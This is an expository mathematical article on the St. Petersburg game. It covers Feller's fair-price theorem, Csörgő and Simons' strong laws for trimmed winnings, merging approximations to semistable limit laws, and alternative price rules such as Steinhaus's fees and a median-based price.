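# Csörgő and Simons on the St. Petersburg game: limit theorems and fair prices

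## The St. Petersburg game and Feller's price for repeated play

The St. Petersburg game is a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite expected payoff, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play it. Peter, the banker, tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul, the gambler, 2 ducats if this happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and in general 2^k if on toss k. From 1993 to 2006, the probabilists Sándor Csörgő and Gordon Simons studied how much Paul should pay to play, mostly when he plays many times or when many Pauls play once each. They started from a price that William Feller had proposed in 1945.

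### A single game

Write X for Paul's winnings in one game. The first head comes on toss k with probability 1/2^k, so the expectation (each payoff times its probability, added up) is

E(X) = 2 · 1/2 + 4 · 1/4 + 8 · 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

If the fair price of a gamble is its expectation, Paul should be willing to pay any finite price to play. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who first posed the problem in 1713, disagreed. In a 1728 letter to his cousin Daniel, he wrote that there ought to be no sane man who "would not happily sell his chance for forty ducats", as translated in *Pooling strategies for St Petersburg gamblers* (Csörgő and Simons, 2006). Csörgő and Simons suppose he reasoned that to win more than 40 ducats Paul must win at least 64, which takes five tails in a row and has a probability of 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

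Bernoulli actually wrote "twenty". In the original game the payoffs were 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, half of those above. *On Steinhaus' resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (Csörgő and Simons, 1993) explains the history in a footnote. The 1713 version used a die and ended at the first six. The coin came in during the 1720s, in Bernoulli's correspondence with the mathematician Gabriel Cramer, who wanted "to render the case more simple" (letter quoted in *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 paper in the proceedings of the St. Petersburg academy made the problem famous. Feller doubled the payoffs two centuries later, and Csörgő and Simons followed him, doubling the old figures to match. The change is convenient because a win of x ducats now has probability exactly 1/x, so each term in the sum above is 1 instead of 1/2.

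Nearly everything that follows rests on how slowly the chance of a big win falls off. Take any amount x of at least 2, and let 2^m be the largest power of 2 that does not exceed x. Paul wins more than x exactly when the first m tosses are all tails, so P(X > x) = 1/2^m. Since 2^m ≤ x < 2^(m+1), this gives

1/x ≤ P(X > x) < 2/x.

The lower bound is exact when x is a power of 2. Just below the next power, the chance is close to the upper bound. For example, Paul's chance of winning more than 63 ducats is still 1/32, almost 2/63. So the product of x and P(X > x) does not converge as x grows. It rises from 1 towards 2 between one power of 2 and the next, then drops back to 1, which is why the later theorems depend on where the number of games lies between two powers of 2.

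Many of those theorems also cover a generalized St. Petersburg game, in which the coin may be biased. Heads comes up with probability p and tails with probability q = 1 − p, and Peter pays q^(−k/α) ducats if the first head comes on toss k, where α > 0 is the tail parameter. The classical game has p = 1/2 and α = 1. Gut (2010), in *Limit theorems for a generalized St Petersburg game*, describes this as the standard definition of the generalized game, though he uses a slightly different scale for the payoffs. The chance of winning more than x lies between 1/x^α and 1/(q x^α) when x is at least the smallest payoff, so huge wins are more frequent when α is smaller. The k-th term of the expectation is (p/q) · q^(k(1 − 1/α)), which is constant for α = 1, grows with k for α below 1, and shrinks geometrically for α above 1. The expectation is therefore infinite exactly when α is at most 1.

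### Three senses of convergence

Let S_n be Paul's total winnings in n independent games. Theorems about S_n for large n come in several strengths, and much of the argument about fair prices depends on which strength a theorem has.

A sequence converges in probability to a limit if the chance that its nth term is further than any fixed margin from the limit tends to zero as n grows. For example, suppose a lamp flashes on day n with probability 1/n, independently of all other days. Its state converges in probability to "dark" because the chance of a flash on day n tends to zero.

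Almost sure convergence is stricter because it requires the whole sequence of results to settle at the limit with probability 1. The lamp's results do not converge in this sense. The sum of its daily chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma it flashes infinitely often with probability 1. If the chance on day n were 1/n², the sum would be finite, the flashes would eventually stop with probability 1, and the convergence would be almost sure. A weak law of large numbers is a result about convergence in probability, and a strong law is a result about almost sure convergence.

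Convergence in distribution concerns only the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Suppose we toss a fair coin n times, subtract n/2 from the number of heads and divide by half the square root of n. As n grows, the chance that the result lies between −1 and 1 tends to about 68 per cent, the figure for the bell curve, but the result itself does not settle on a value. We can use a limit of this sort to find how likely Paul is to win more than he paid, but not to predict how much he will win.

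### Feller's theorem and a proof

A rough count suggests how fast S_n should grow. In 1,024 games Paul can expect about 512 wins of 2 ducats, 256 wins of 4, 128 of 8, and so on up to one win of 1,024. Each of these ten sizes brings in about 1,024 ducats, for a total of 10,240, or 10 per game. For n games, the same count gives n Log n ducats, where Log is the logarithm to base 2. But it leaves out wins above 1,024, and the probability of at least one such win in 1,024 games is about 63 per cent.

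Feller proved in 1945 that the omission does not matter in the long run, provided one measures on the right scale. His weak law is

S_n / (n Log n) → 1 in probability.

The tail bound and Chebyshev's inequality are enough to prove it. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity lies further than d from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by d². The inequality does not apply directly to S_n, because X has no finite mean or variance. We therefore count any win larger than n Log n as zero, and write S′_n for the total winnings after this change.

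The cut rarely changes the sum, because S′_n and S_n are equal unless some win exceeds n Log n. By the tail bound, a single win does so with probability below 2/(n Log n), so the probability that any of the n wins does is below n times this, or 2/Log n.

The mean μ_n of a cut win is the number of powers 2, 4, 8, … up to n Log n, because each payoff 2^k kept by the cut contributes exactly 1. This number is the whole-number part of Log n + Log Log n. Log Log n grows without limit but far more slowly than Log n, so μ_n / Log n tends to 1.

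It remains to bound the spread. The variance of a cut win is at most the mean of its square, and here each surviving payoff contributes 2^k · 2^k / 2^k = 2^k. The sum 2 + 4 + 8 + … up to the cut is less than twice the cut, or 2n Log n. For n independent games the variance of S′_n is then below 2n² Log n. Chebyshev's inequality with d = εn Log n gives

P( |S′_n − nμ_n| > εn Log n ) < 2 / (ε² Log n).

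Adding the two error probabilities shows that S_n / (n Log n) differs from μ_n / Log n by more than ε with probability below (2 + 2/ε²) / Log n. This bound tends to zero for every fixed ε, and μ_n / Log n tends to 1, so the theorem follows.

The argument works with the cut at n (Log n)^a for any a strictly between 0 and 2. The chance that at least one of the n wins exceeds the cut is below 2/(Log n)^a, and the Chebyshev term is of order 1/(Log n)^(2−a), so both tend to zero. Taking a = 1 makes both bounds shrink at the same rate.

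That rate is slow because of the game itself, not because the proof is crude. For 2^20 games, a little over a million, Feller's price is about 21 million ducats. The chance that at least one of these games pays more than this whole sum is about 6 per cent. Wins this large relative to Feller's price keep occurring however long Paul plays, which is why the corresponding strong law fails.

Gut and Martin-Löf (2015), in *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited*, extend the weak law to a biased coin. Their proof uses the same tail and truncated mean as the proof above, but applies a general weak law instead of Chebyshev's inequality. They show that for the generalized game with α = 1, S_n divided by n log n tends to p/q in probability, where the logarithm has base 1/q. If heads has probability 1/3, for example, the payoffs are the powers of 1.5, and the price for 1,024 games is about 8.5 ducats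 per game, compared with 10 for a fair coin.

### In what sense the price is fair

Feller's price is n Log n ducats for n games, or Log n ducats per game. In an abstract of *Note on the law of large numbers and "fair" games*, Feller (1946) explained that he meant "fair" in the sense that the probable gain or loss is "of smaller order of magnitude than the accumulated entrance fees". By the ordinary law of large numbers, a game with a positive, finite expectation is also fair in this sense when its price equals that expectation. Feller in effect kept the usual justification for pricing a game at its expectation and applied it to a game whose infinite expectation is useless as a price.

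The drawback is that the price per game can no longer be constant. The mathematician Hugo Steinhaus pointed this out in a short note of 1949, which the 1993 paper by Csörgő and Simons recovered from obscurity. He observed that a constant fee balances gains and losses in most popular games, but that the fee has to vary when the expectation is infinite. If Paul pays a fixed fee of c ducats per game, he is practically certain to come out ahead in a long enough series, because the ratio of his average winnings over n games to Log n is close to 1, and Log n exceeds c once n is greater than 2^c. A longer series gives him a chance at larger prizes, and every doubling of n adds one ducat to Feller's price per game. The price still grows slowly, from 10 ducats per game for 1,024 games to 20 for about a million, and it reaches Bernoulli's forty only at 2^40 games, which is more than a trillion.

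The formula doesn't work for short series. It gives a price of zero for one game and a total of 2 ducats for two games, although Paul always collects at least 4 ducats from two games. Feller's theorem concerns large n, and even then it determines the total price only up to a factor that tends to 1. If Peter charges 5 ducats more per game, the ratio of S_n to the new price still tends to 1, so the new price is equally fair in Feller's sense. Yet over a million games it costs Paul 5 million ducats more. Peter could also charge Log k ducats for the k-th game. The total would be about 1.44n ducats less than n Log n, and the weak law would still hold.

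Fairness in this sense also does not mean that the two players have equal chances of ending ahead. In his abstract, Feller announced a game in which the expected loss is zero and yet the probability that the player has lost money after n trials tends to 1. In one such game, Paul pays 1 ducat and receives 2^k ducats with probability 1/(2^k k(k+1)), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and otherwise nothing. His expected receipts are 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) + … = 1, exactly the fee. But part of that 1 comes from prizes so rare that n games will probably not produce any of them. The truncation argument, this time with the cut at n/Log n, shows that for large n Paul has very probably lost about n/Log n ducats. The law of large numbers still holds, because this loss tends to zero relative to the n ducats he has paid in fees.

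The imbalance is reversed in the St. Petersburg game at Feller's price, where Peter is ahead after only about a fifth of long series. In his textbook, Feller nevertheless treated the matter as more or less closed, remarking that "the modern student will hardly understand the mysterious discussions of this 'paradox'", but Csörgő and Simons thought there was more to say.

### Csörgő and Simons

Sándor Csörgő (1947–2008) spent most of his career at the University of Szeged in Hungary and a long period in the 1990s at the University of Michigan. Gordon Simons worked at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Their 1993 paper discussed Steinhaus's note and compared his price with Feller's. They then wrote two papers on trimmed sums, which are Paul's total after his largest wins are removed. The 1995 paper covered how to calculate the distributions of these sums, and the 1996 paper gave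 a strong law for them. In 2002 they studied players who share their winnings and the problem of comparing two infinite expectations. *Laws of large numbers for cooperative St. Petersburg gamblers* (Csörgő and Simons, 2005) proved a weak law for general sharing arrangements, and the 2006 paper identified the best ones. Csörgő developed much of the underlying distribution theory in papers of his own.

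This work was meant to lead to a book, *Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*. The 1993 paper announced it as forthcoming, with a working bibliography of more than 340 entries, and relied on it for a full theory of the distribution of S_n. The 2006 paper still listed it as a manuscript in preparation, with the date 2008. Csörgő died on 14 February 2008, and the obituary on the University of Szeged's memorial page, *Csörgő Sándor*, says that the monograph "will remain unfinished". It appears never to have been published. The theory is in the journal papers, and the central approximation that the 1993 paper took from the book is proved in Csörgő's *Rates of merge in generalized St. Petersburg games* (2002).

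## Trimmed winnings: what happens when the largest wins are removed

Feller's weak law concerns Paul's total winnings S_n after a fixed, large number of games n. If Paul keeps playing, the ratio S_n/(n Log n) does not converge. Csörgő and Simons showed that it does converge if his largest win so far is left out of the total.

### Why the ratio keeps jumping

With probability 1, the ratio S_n/(n Log n) has lower limit 1 and upper limit infinity. Györfi and Kevei (2010), in *On the rate of convergence of the St. Petersburg game*, credit this result to Chow and Robbins (1961) and Adler (1990). The ratio comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often, but it also exceeds every bound infinitely often.

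Single wins are enough to cause the jumps, as Gut and Martin-Löf (2018) show in *An Asymmetric St. Petersburg Game with Trimming*. For any c > 0, the tail bound implies that game n alone pays more than c·n Log n ducats with probability at least 1/(c n Log n). The 2^k games from number 2^k up to 2^(k+1) together add at least 1/(2c(k+1)) to the sum of these probabilities, so the sum diverges like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. Because the games are independent, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that infinitely many such wins occur with probability 1, and each lifts S_n above c times Feller's price.

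Games that pay more than Feller's price for the whole series so far are rare. The expected number between the millionth game and the trillionth is about 0.7.

A different price would not help. Kesseböhmer and Schindler (2016), in *Strong Laws of Large Numbers for Intermediately Trimmed Sums*, cite Aaronson's theorem that for independent non-negative wins with an infinite mean, S_n/d_n almost surely has an upper limit of infinity or a lower limit of zero, whatever positive prices d_n Peter sets. According to *The Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund-Type Strong Law of Large Numbers with General Normalizing Sequences* (2021), Csörgő and Simons found roughly how high the price must be for this ratio to tend to zero in the St. Petersburg game. It does so almost surely if the price is n log n · (log log n)^(1+γ) for some γ > 0, but its upper limit is still infinite if the price is n log n · log log n · log log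 log n. At the first price Peter is eventually ahead for good, but only because Paul's winnings have become a negligible fraction of what he pays.

### The strong law of 1996

Csörgő and Simons (1996), in *A strong law of large numbers for trimmed sums*, considered games in which Peter may withhold a fixed number of Paul's largest wins. If he withholds just one, then

(S_n − max(X_1, …, X_n)) / (n Log n) → 1 almost surely.

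The limit is the same if he withholds the two largest wins, or the ten largest, or any other fixed number.

Removing one win is enough because two wins that are large compared with Feller's price rarely occur together. For n between 2^k and 2^(k+1), that price is at least k·2^k ducats. The chance that one of the first 2^(k+1) games pays more than a fixed multiple of k·2^k is of order 1/k, and these chances have an infinite sum over k. The chance that two games do so is of order 1/k², which has a finite sum, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many k for which Paul has two wins of this size in the first 2^(k+1) games.

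A slightly lower threshold turns this into a short proof. Let b = 2^k · k^(3/4).

- The first 2^(k+1) games contain fewer than 2·4^k pairs. Both wins in a given pair exceed b with probability below (2/b)², so the chance of two wins above b is below 8/k^(3/2).
- Now count every win above b as zero. Each cut win has variance below 2b, as in the proof of Feller's law. Kolmogorov's inequality extends Chebyshev's bound to all the partial sums at once. By this inequality, the cut total strays more than ε·k·2^k from its mean somewhere in the block with probability below 4/(ε² k^(5/4)).

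Both bounds have finite sums over k, so with probability 1 both kinds of exception eventually stop. From then on, the trimmed total differs from the cut total by at most b, and b/(k·2^k) tends to 0. The mean of a cut win is the whole-number part of k + (3/4) Log k, and its ratio to Log n tends to 1, which proves the theorem for one withheld win. Any further win that Peter withholds is also at most b, so withholding a fixed number of them doesn't change the limit. Since the full total is never smaller than the trimmed total, the theorem also explains why the full total has a lower limit of 1.

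Peter can get the same stability by limiting his payments. Györfi and Kevei proved that the strong law holds for n games if he pays at most n ducats in any one game.

In the actual game, Peter has to pay the largest win in full. Csörgő and Simons wrote in 2006 that Feller's price "will not satisfy Peter", and that laws of large numbers cannot produce a satisfactory price. They referred to an explanation that Csörgő had based on the 1996 results. A win of the order of n ducats becomes negligible when divided by n Log n, but it can easily determine who ends up ahead. Their own price rule therefore uses the distribution of S_n.

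### Games with heavier tails

The 1996 paper covers more than the classical game. A tail varies regularly with index −α if it is x^(−α) times a factor, such as a logarithm, whose relative change when x doubles tends to zero as x grows. The St. Petersburg tail does not vary regularly, because x·P(X > x) keeps oscillating. Csörgő and Simons required only that the tail lie between two regularly varying tails with the same index. They characterized when the trimmed totals are stable for such tails. The generalized game satisfies this condition for every α, since its tail lies between two fixed multiples of x^(−α).

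When α > 1, the expectation is finite and the ordinary strong law holds without trimming. When α = 1, the total winnings from n games, minus the largest win and divided by n log n (with logarithms to base 1/q), converge almost surely to p/q, the same constant as in the weak law.

When α is below 1, no fixed number of removals gives a strong law with a positive constant as its limit. With a fair coin and α = 1/2, Peter pays 4^k ducats if the first head comes on toss k. In 1,024 games Paul can expect about 512 wins of 4 ducats, 256 of 16, and so on up to one win of about a million. That one win accounts for about half of the expected total from these ten sizes, whereas in the classical game each size accounts for a tenth. If Peter takes it away, the next few wins dominate what is left. Gut and Martin-Löf show that S_n/n² for this game converges in distribution along the powers of 2, but the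 limit is random rather than constant. Kesseböhmer and Schindler point out that, by a theorem of Kesten, a strong law after a fixed number of removals is possible only if the full total obeys a weak law.

Trimming still makes the jumps smaller. For α = 1/2, the chance that r + 1 wins exceed n² (Log n)^δ somewhere in block k is of order 1/k^(δ(r+1)/2), and the sum of these chances over k is finite when δ is greater than 2/(r+1). Without trimming, the largest win eventually stays below n² (Log n)^δ only for δ above 2. The largest remaining win eventually stays below that level for every δ above 1 after one removal, and for every δ above 1/2 after three.

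A real strong law requires Peter to withhold more wins as the series gets longer. Kesseböhmer and Schindler proved that a suitable number of withheld wins exists whenever the win is non-negative and has an infinite mean, and that this number can be a vanishing fraction of the n games played. When the tail varies regularly with α below 1, the number has to grow faster than log log n, which is only about 3.3 for a trillion games.

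### Exact results for a few games

In two games, the smaller win is 2^k ducats with probability 3/4^k, so its mean is 3 · (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3 ducats. The infinite expectation therefore comes entirely from the larger win. If Peter withholds the largest of three wins, the other two total 6⅔ ducats on average.

Berkes, Györfi and Kevei (2015), in *Tail probabilities of St. Petersburg sums, trimmed sums, and their limit*, found the tail of the trimmed total for any fixed number n of games. For the total without its largest win to exceed a huge amount x, at least two wins must be large. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of wins, and both wins in a pair exceed x with probability between 1/x² and 4/x². The chance that the trimmed total exceeds x is close to the number of pairs times this probability, except when x is just above a power of 2. Two wins equal to that power can then be enough, because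 the smaller wins can bring the trimmed total above x. A tail of order x^(−2) means that the trimmed total has a finite mean but an infinite variance. After r removals the order is x^(−(r+1)), so a second removal makes the variance finite too.

On a logarithmic scale, their histogram of total winnings from 128 games has a main hump and a row of separate smaller ones. The smaller humps come from series in which one very large win makes up nearly the whole total, and they almost disappear in the histogram that leaves out the largest win.

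Csörgő and Simons (1995), in *Precision Calculation of Distributions for Trimmed Sums*, developed a recursive method for calculating exact probabilities for trimmed winnings. For any given amount, the method needs only finitely many arithmetic operations, even though the withheld win has infinitely many possible values. This is because the size of the withheld win matters only in comparison with the wins that Paul keeps. For example, if Peter withholds the largest of three wins and Paul keeps 4 ducats, Paul must have kept two wins of 2 ducats, and the third win may be anything. The probability that Paul keeps 4 ducats is therefore the probability of at least two 2-ducat wins in three games, which is 1/2. Csörgő and Simons used the method for a detailed numerical study of Feller's law and its trimmed version, and to test how well Stigler's theorem on the limiting distribution of trimmed sums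 works for this game.

Simulations by Györfi and Kevei indicate how slow the convergence in Feller's law is. For each number of games n, they ran 20,000 series and averaged Log S_n. Converted back into ducats, the average was about 2.3 times Feller's price for 8 games and 1.7 times for 64. The variance of Log S_n for 64 games was 1.10, but it fell to 0.32 when they capped every win at n Log n ducats.

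### Ties and dependent sequences

In a long series of games, two or more tie for Paul's largest win with a probability of about 28 per cent, which follows from a limit distribution that Gut and Martin-Löf derived. They studied what happens when Peter withholds all the tied wins, so the number of wins removed is random. The ratio of Paul's remaining winnings to n Log n still tends to 1 in probability, but they could not determine whether it also does so almost surely.

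The block argument above appears to answer their question. From some point on, Paul never has two wins above b, so any wins tied for largest are at most b each. One can also show that, with probability 1, fewer than k^(1/8) wins tie for largest once k is large. The tied wins therefore total less than 2^k · k^(7/8) ducats, which is too little to affect the limit.

Trimmed laws of this kind also occur in number theory. Diamond and Vaaler proved one for the digits of continued fractions, which are not independent. Giuliano and Hadjikyriakou (2025), in *Strong laws of large numbers for lightly trimmed sums*, proved one for a class of Oppenheim expansions that includes the Lüroth, Engel and Sylvester expansions. Oppenheim expansions represent a number between 0 and 1 by a sequence of whole-number digits. They added up ratios formed from successive digits and showed that the sum without its largest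 term, divided by n log n, tends almost surely to a constant. In the proof, they rounded the ratios up so that the rounded values are independent. For Oppenheim expansions in general, they obtained only upper bounds.

Some dependent sequences need more trimming. *Trimmed strong laws and distributional limits for exponentially mixing systems* (2026) describes an example by Schindler based on the doubling map, which doubles a number and keeps the fractional part. A number very close to 0 stays close to 0 for many steps, so large values arrive in clusters, and removing a fixed number of them leaves too many behind. In Schindler's example, it takes slightly more than (log log log N)/log 2 removals for N terms. The block argument for the St. Petersburg game avoids this problem because the games are independent, so one huge win does not make another more likely.

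### From a long series to one game

In *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed using long-run averages to value a single play. A game has a strong, or ordinary, expectation if the sum of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities is finite and does not depend on the order of the terms. The average S_n/n then converges to this value almost surely. A game has a weak expectation μ if S_n/n converges to μ in probability.

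Easwaran's main example was the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004. If a fair coin first lands heads on toss n, the player receives 2^n/n dollars when n is odd and pays that amount when n is even. The expectation would be 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, but rearranging the terms of this series can give any sum. The average gain per play also does not converge as the number of plays grows. Yet after any given large number of plays, the average is probably close to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, which Easwaran took as the value of the game.

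The St. Petersburg game has no finite weak expectation, because the average win S_n/n grows like Log n. This average tends to infinity almost surely, since the lower limit of S_n/(n Log n) is 1. It still grows like Log n when the largest win is removed, so the trimmed total gives no constant price per game, even though its mean is finite for every fixed n.

Easwaran applied the weak expectation to a single play because, he argued, anyone who repeatedly pays slightly more than that for the game will very probably end up behind. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, object that this argument ignores outcomes of very small probability, and that the result depends on which ones it ignores. The average of n Pasadena games becomes infinitely desirable if the player disregards only the rare huge losses, and infinitely bad if the player disregards only the rare huge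 gains.

A defender could reply that the convergence holds for every sufficiently large n, not just for one, but Sprenger and Heesen answer that the same problem arises for each such n. They also do not accept that the player should cut gains and losses evenly, because that assumes the point in dispute, that one way of ignoring outcomes is privileged. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

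Supporters of Easwaran's view can reply that the familiar long-run defence of ordinary expectations also reasons from many plays to one. But ordinary expected utility can also be defended with axioms about individual choices, and Fine showed that a standard set of these axioms allows any value for the Pasadena game.

In the St. Petersburg game, it seems especially doubtful that long-run results determine what Paul should pay for a single game. At any fixed price per game, he will almost surely eventually be ahead and stay ahead. If that determined the price of one game, no finite price would be too high. Yet at 40 ducats he gains from only one game in 32, and he would have to play well over a hundred billion games before he was more likely than not to be ahead.

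Sprenger and Heesen's own proposal is to assume that the utility of money is bounded. They proved that, as n grows, people with different bounded utilities will all come to value the average of n plays of a game at its weak expectation, if it has one, even if they disagree about a single play. Under the same assumption, each person's price for one St. Petersburg game is finite, but their price for receiving the average of n games rises without limit, because that average will very probably exceed any given amount once n is large enough.

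## Merging distributions and a price tied to the chance of winning

Peter can lose money in most series of n games even if the percentage error in the price approaches zero as n grows. To find how often he profits at a given price, we need the probabilities of the possible totals S_n. The Swedish mathematician Anders Martin-Löf proved the first limit theorem for these probabilities in 1985, for series whose length is a power of 2. Csörgő found an approximation that works for every length, and he and Simons used it to set a price.

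### Martin-Löf's theorem

Martin-Löf showed that S_n/n − Log n, Paul's profit or loss per game at Feller's price, converges in distribution as n runs through the powers of 2.

To see where the limit comes from, sort the wins by size, as in the rough count behind Feller's price. In n = 2^k games, Paul can expect 2^(−m) wins of 2^m · n ducats, where m may be negative. Let N_m be the actual number. For large n it has almost exactly a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare independent events, and the counts for different sizes are almost independent. (This fails for the smallest wins, but their fluctuations hardly matter.) Each size adds 2^m N_m to Paul's average win, with a mean of 1. There are k = Log n sizes from 2 ducats up to n ducats, so subtracting Log n removes the mean of every size up to n. In the limit this leaves

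W = Σ_{m ≤ 0} (2^m N_m − 1) + Σ_{m ≥ 1} 2^m N_m.

The first sum has mean 0 and variance 2. The second sum comes from single wins above n ducats, and Feller's price includes nothing for these. Each size of win in the second sum still contributes 1 to the mean, so W has an infinite mean, as a single game does.

### A different limit for each position

Other values of n require the position parameter γ_n, which is n divided by the smallest power of 2 that is at least n. It is 1 for 1,024 games, 3/4 for 768 games, and just above 1/2 for 1,025 games. Measured in units of n, the possible wins are powers of 2 divided by γ_n. For 768 games, for example, a single win can be 4/3 or 8/3 of n, but nothing in between.

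This is enough to rule out a common limit. If n is a large power of 2, the chance that at least one win exceeds 1.5n is about 63 per cent. If n is three quarters of a large power of 2, it is about 53 per cent. These two figures keep alternating as n grows. Csörgő and Simons explain that a classical criterion of Doeblin and Gnedenko also excludes a limit for S_n along all n, whatever constants one subtracts and divides by.

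Csörgő and Rossitza Dodunekova found all the possible limits in 1991. Along a subsequence of values of n, S_n/n − Log n converges in distribution exactly when γ_n approaches a limit γ. Here 1/2 and 1 count as the same point, because 1,024 and 1,025 games give nearly the same distribution. The limit W_γ has the same form as W, but with wins of size 2^m/γ, counts with means γ/2^m, and an added constant Log(1/γ). Martin-Löf's limit is the case γ = 1. He had called his paper "A limit theorem which clarifies the 'Petersburg paradox'", and Csörgő and Dodunekova replied in a friendly spirit that there were as many clarifications as there are real numbers. In *The limiting distribution of the St. Petersburg game* (1995), Vardi computed the characteristic functions (Fourier transforms) of these limits and showed that these functions are continuous and self-similar, but nowhere differentiable.

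The limits are semistable. Kevei's doctoral thesis *Szemistabilis eloszlások geometriai parciális vonzástartományából vett véletlen változók lineáris kombinációi* (2009), which Csörgő supervised, defines semistable laws as the limits of suitably centred and scaled sums along subsequences in which the ratio of each term to the one before converges to a constant. In this game the constant is 2. By a scaling relation that Martin-Löf found, the average of two independent copies of W has the same distribution as W + 1. The extra 1 is the ducat that every doubling of n adds to Feller's price per game. The average of three copies, after subtracting Log 3, has the distribution for γ = 3/4. With a stable law such as the bell curve, the average of any number of copies has the original distribution after shifting and rescaling.

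### Csörgő's merging theorem

Csörgő proved in 2002 that one can use the family of limits for every n, by choosing the member whose γ equals γ_n. Write G_γ(x) for the probability that W_γ is at most x. For every ε > 0 and all sufficiently large n,

| P(S_n/n − Log n ≤ x) − G_{γ_n}(x) | ≤ (1 + ε) · (π/8) · (Log n)²/n

for all x at once. Neither distribution settles down as n grows, but they merge. Berkes, in *Strong approximation and a central limit theorem for St. Petersburg sums*, describes the movement as a circular path: as n goes from one power of 2 to the next, the approximating distribution travels once round the family and returns to where it started.

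Csörgő and Simons had already announced the approximation in 1993, with an error of the same order for Feller's price. Without the factor 1 + ε, the error bound is about 0.04 for 1,024 games and 0.00015 for 2^20 games. The error bounds in the proof of Feller's law shrink far more slowly.

Pap (2009), in *The accuracy of merging approximation in generalized St. Petersburg games*, explains that the theorem also covers biased coins and other tail parameters. For α below 1, the error is of order 1/n. For α between 1 and 2, it is of order 1/n^((2−α)/α), so the approximation gets worse as α approaches 2, where the bell curve applies instead. Csörgö and Megyesi (2002), in *Merging to semistable laws*, proved merging without error rates for a much wider class of sums, including some with their largest terms removed.

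In *Merging asymptotic expansions in generalized St. Petersburg games* (2007), Csörgő added correction terms built from derivatives of the limit distributions. For the classical game, these terms reduce the error from order (Log n)²/n to order 1/n. The largest correction is of order (Log n)²/n, so the 2002 rate is the best possible for the uncorrected approximation. In *Merging asymptotic expansions for cooperative gamblers in generalized St. Petersburg games*, Csörgő and Kevei later added a term missing from the 2007 expansion. Pap had noticed the omission, which matters mainly for α between 1 and 2.

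Csörgő and Kevei also compared the approximations with 10,000 simulations of weighted sums of winnings. For sums of only 12 classical games, even the uncorrected approximation was reasonably good. G_γ has no simple formula, but one can compute it numerically from its characteristic function after a change of variable that Simons suggested.

### The price for an agreed chance

Suppose Peter and Paul agree that Peter should come out ahead with probability p. Let Q(p) be the p-quantile of W_γ for γ = γ_n, which is the amount that W_γ stays below with probability p. Then

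P( S_n ≤ n(Q(p) + Log n) ) = P( S_n/n − Log n ≤ Q(p) ) ≈ p,

and the merging theorem bounds the error. The price for n games is therefore n(Q(p) + Log n) ducats, or Log n + Q(p) per game. Csörgő and Simons proposed this rule in 2006 for values of p between 1/2 and 1.

Feller's price corresponds to Q(p) = 0. According to Csörgő and Simons, this p lies between 0.2070 and 0.2073 for every γ, so Paul comes out ahead in about 79 per cent of long series. To give both players equal chances, Peter must charge about 2.6 ducats per game more than Feller's price, since Q(1/2) lies between 2.5844 and 2.6050, depending on γ.

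Feller's law still holds, because errors of order n don't affect it. By the merging theorem, S_n behaves like n Log n + nW_γ for large n. Feller's price equals the first term, so Paul is ahead when the second term is positive, which it usually is.

### Steinhaus's fees

Steinhaus's note of 1949 contains another price rule, with a different fee for each game. Write down a row of 2s with a blank after each one. Put a 4 in every second blank, starting with the first, then an 8 in every second remaining blank, and so on. The result is

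2, 4, 2, 8, 2, 4, 2, 16, 2, 4, 2, 8, …

The fee for game j is twice the largest power of 2 that divides j. Half of the fees are 2 ducats, a quarter are 4, an eighth are 8, and so on, which exactly matches the long-run frequencies of Paul's winnings. Steinhaus called the game fair in this new sense. He thought a man who would refuse a large constant fee would accept this schedule, because he would pay large fees only as often as he won such amounts.

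Csörgő and Simons worked out the total s(n) of the first n fees in 1993. Write n as a sum of distinct powers of 2. Each power 2^r in this sum contributes (r + 2) · 2^r ducats. For example, 6 = 4 + 2, so the first six games cost 4 · 4 + 3 · 2 = 22 ducats. They also showed that

s(n) = n(Log n + ξ(γ_n)),

where the function ξ takes values above 0 and up to 2. It equals 2 when n is a power of 2, and it is close to 0 when n is slightly smaller than a large power of 2. Steinhaus's total is therefore always above Feller's, but it satisfies the same weak law.

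The uneven premium makes the rule erratic. For 1,023 games, Steinhaus's total is 10,240 ducats, only about 11 more than Feller's, but the next game alone costs 2,048 ducats. Csörgő and Simons found a similar jump when they calculated exact probabilities for short series. Under Steinhaus's rule, the probability that Peter at least breaks even rises from 0.2084 for 31 games to 0.4465 for 32, when the price is 224 ducats. Feller's price for 32 games is 160 ducats, which gives Peter a probability of 0.1789.

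In long series, Peter's chance of winning under Steinhaus's rule varies between 0.2071 and 0.4421, and so stays below one half. One reason is that the fees match the frequencies of the winnings only up to a certain size. None of the first 1,024 fees exceeds 2,048 ducats, but there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one of Paul's first 1,024 wins does.

| Rule | Price for n games | Price for 1,024 games | Peter's limiting chance of profit |
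|---|---|---|---|
| Feller | n Log n | 10,240 | 0.2070 to 0.2073 |
| Steinhaus | s(n) | 12,288 | 0.2071 to 0.4421 |
| Median | n(Log n + Q(1/2)) | about 12,890 to 12,910 | 0.5 |

For 1,024 games, Steinhaus's price is only about 5 per cent below the median price. His rule favours Peter most when the number of games is a power of 2, as it is here.

### What the contract leaves open

The theorem does not determine p. Csörgő and Simons imagine Paul arguing for equal chances: "half the time you win, half the time I win". They expected most sane Peters to refuse, because the amounts at stake are so unequal. Every game pays at least 2 ducats, so at the median price for 1,024 games Peter can gain at most about 10,860 ducats, while his possible loss has no limit. There is about a 1.6 per cent chance that at least one of the 1,024 games pays 131,072 ducats or more, over ten times what he received for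 the whole series.

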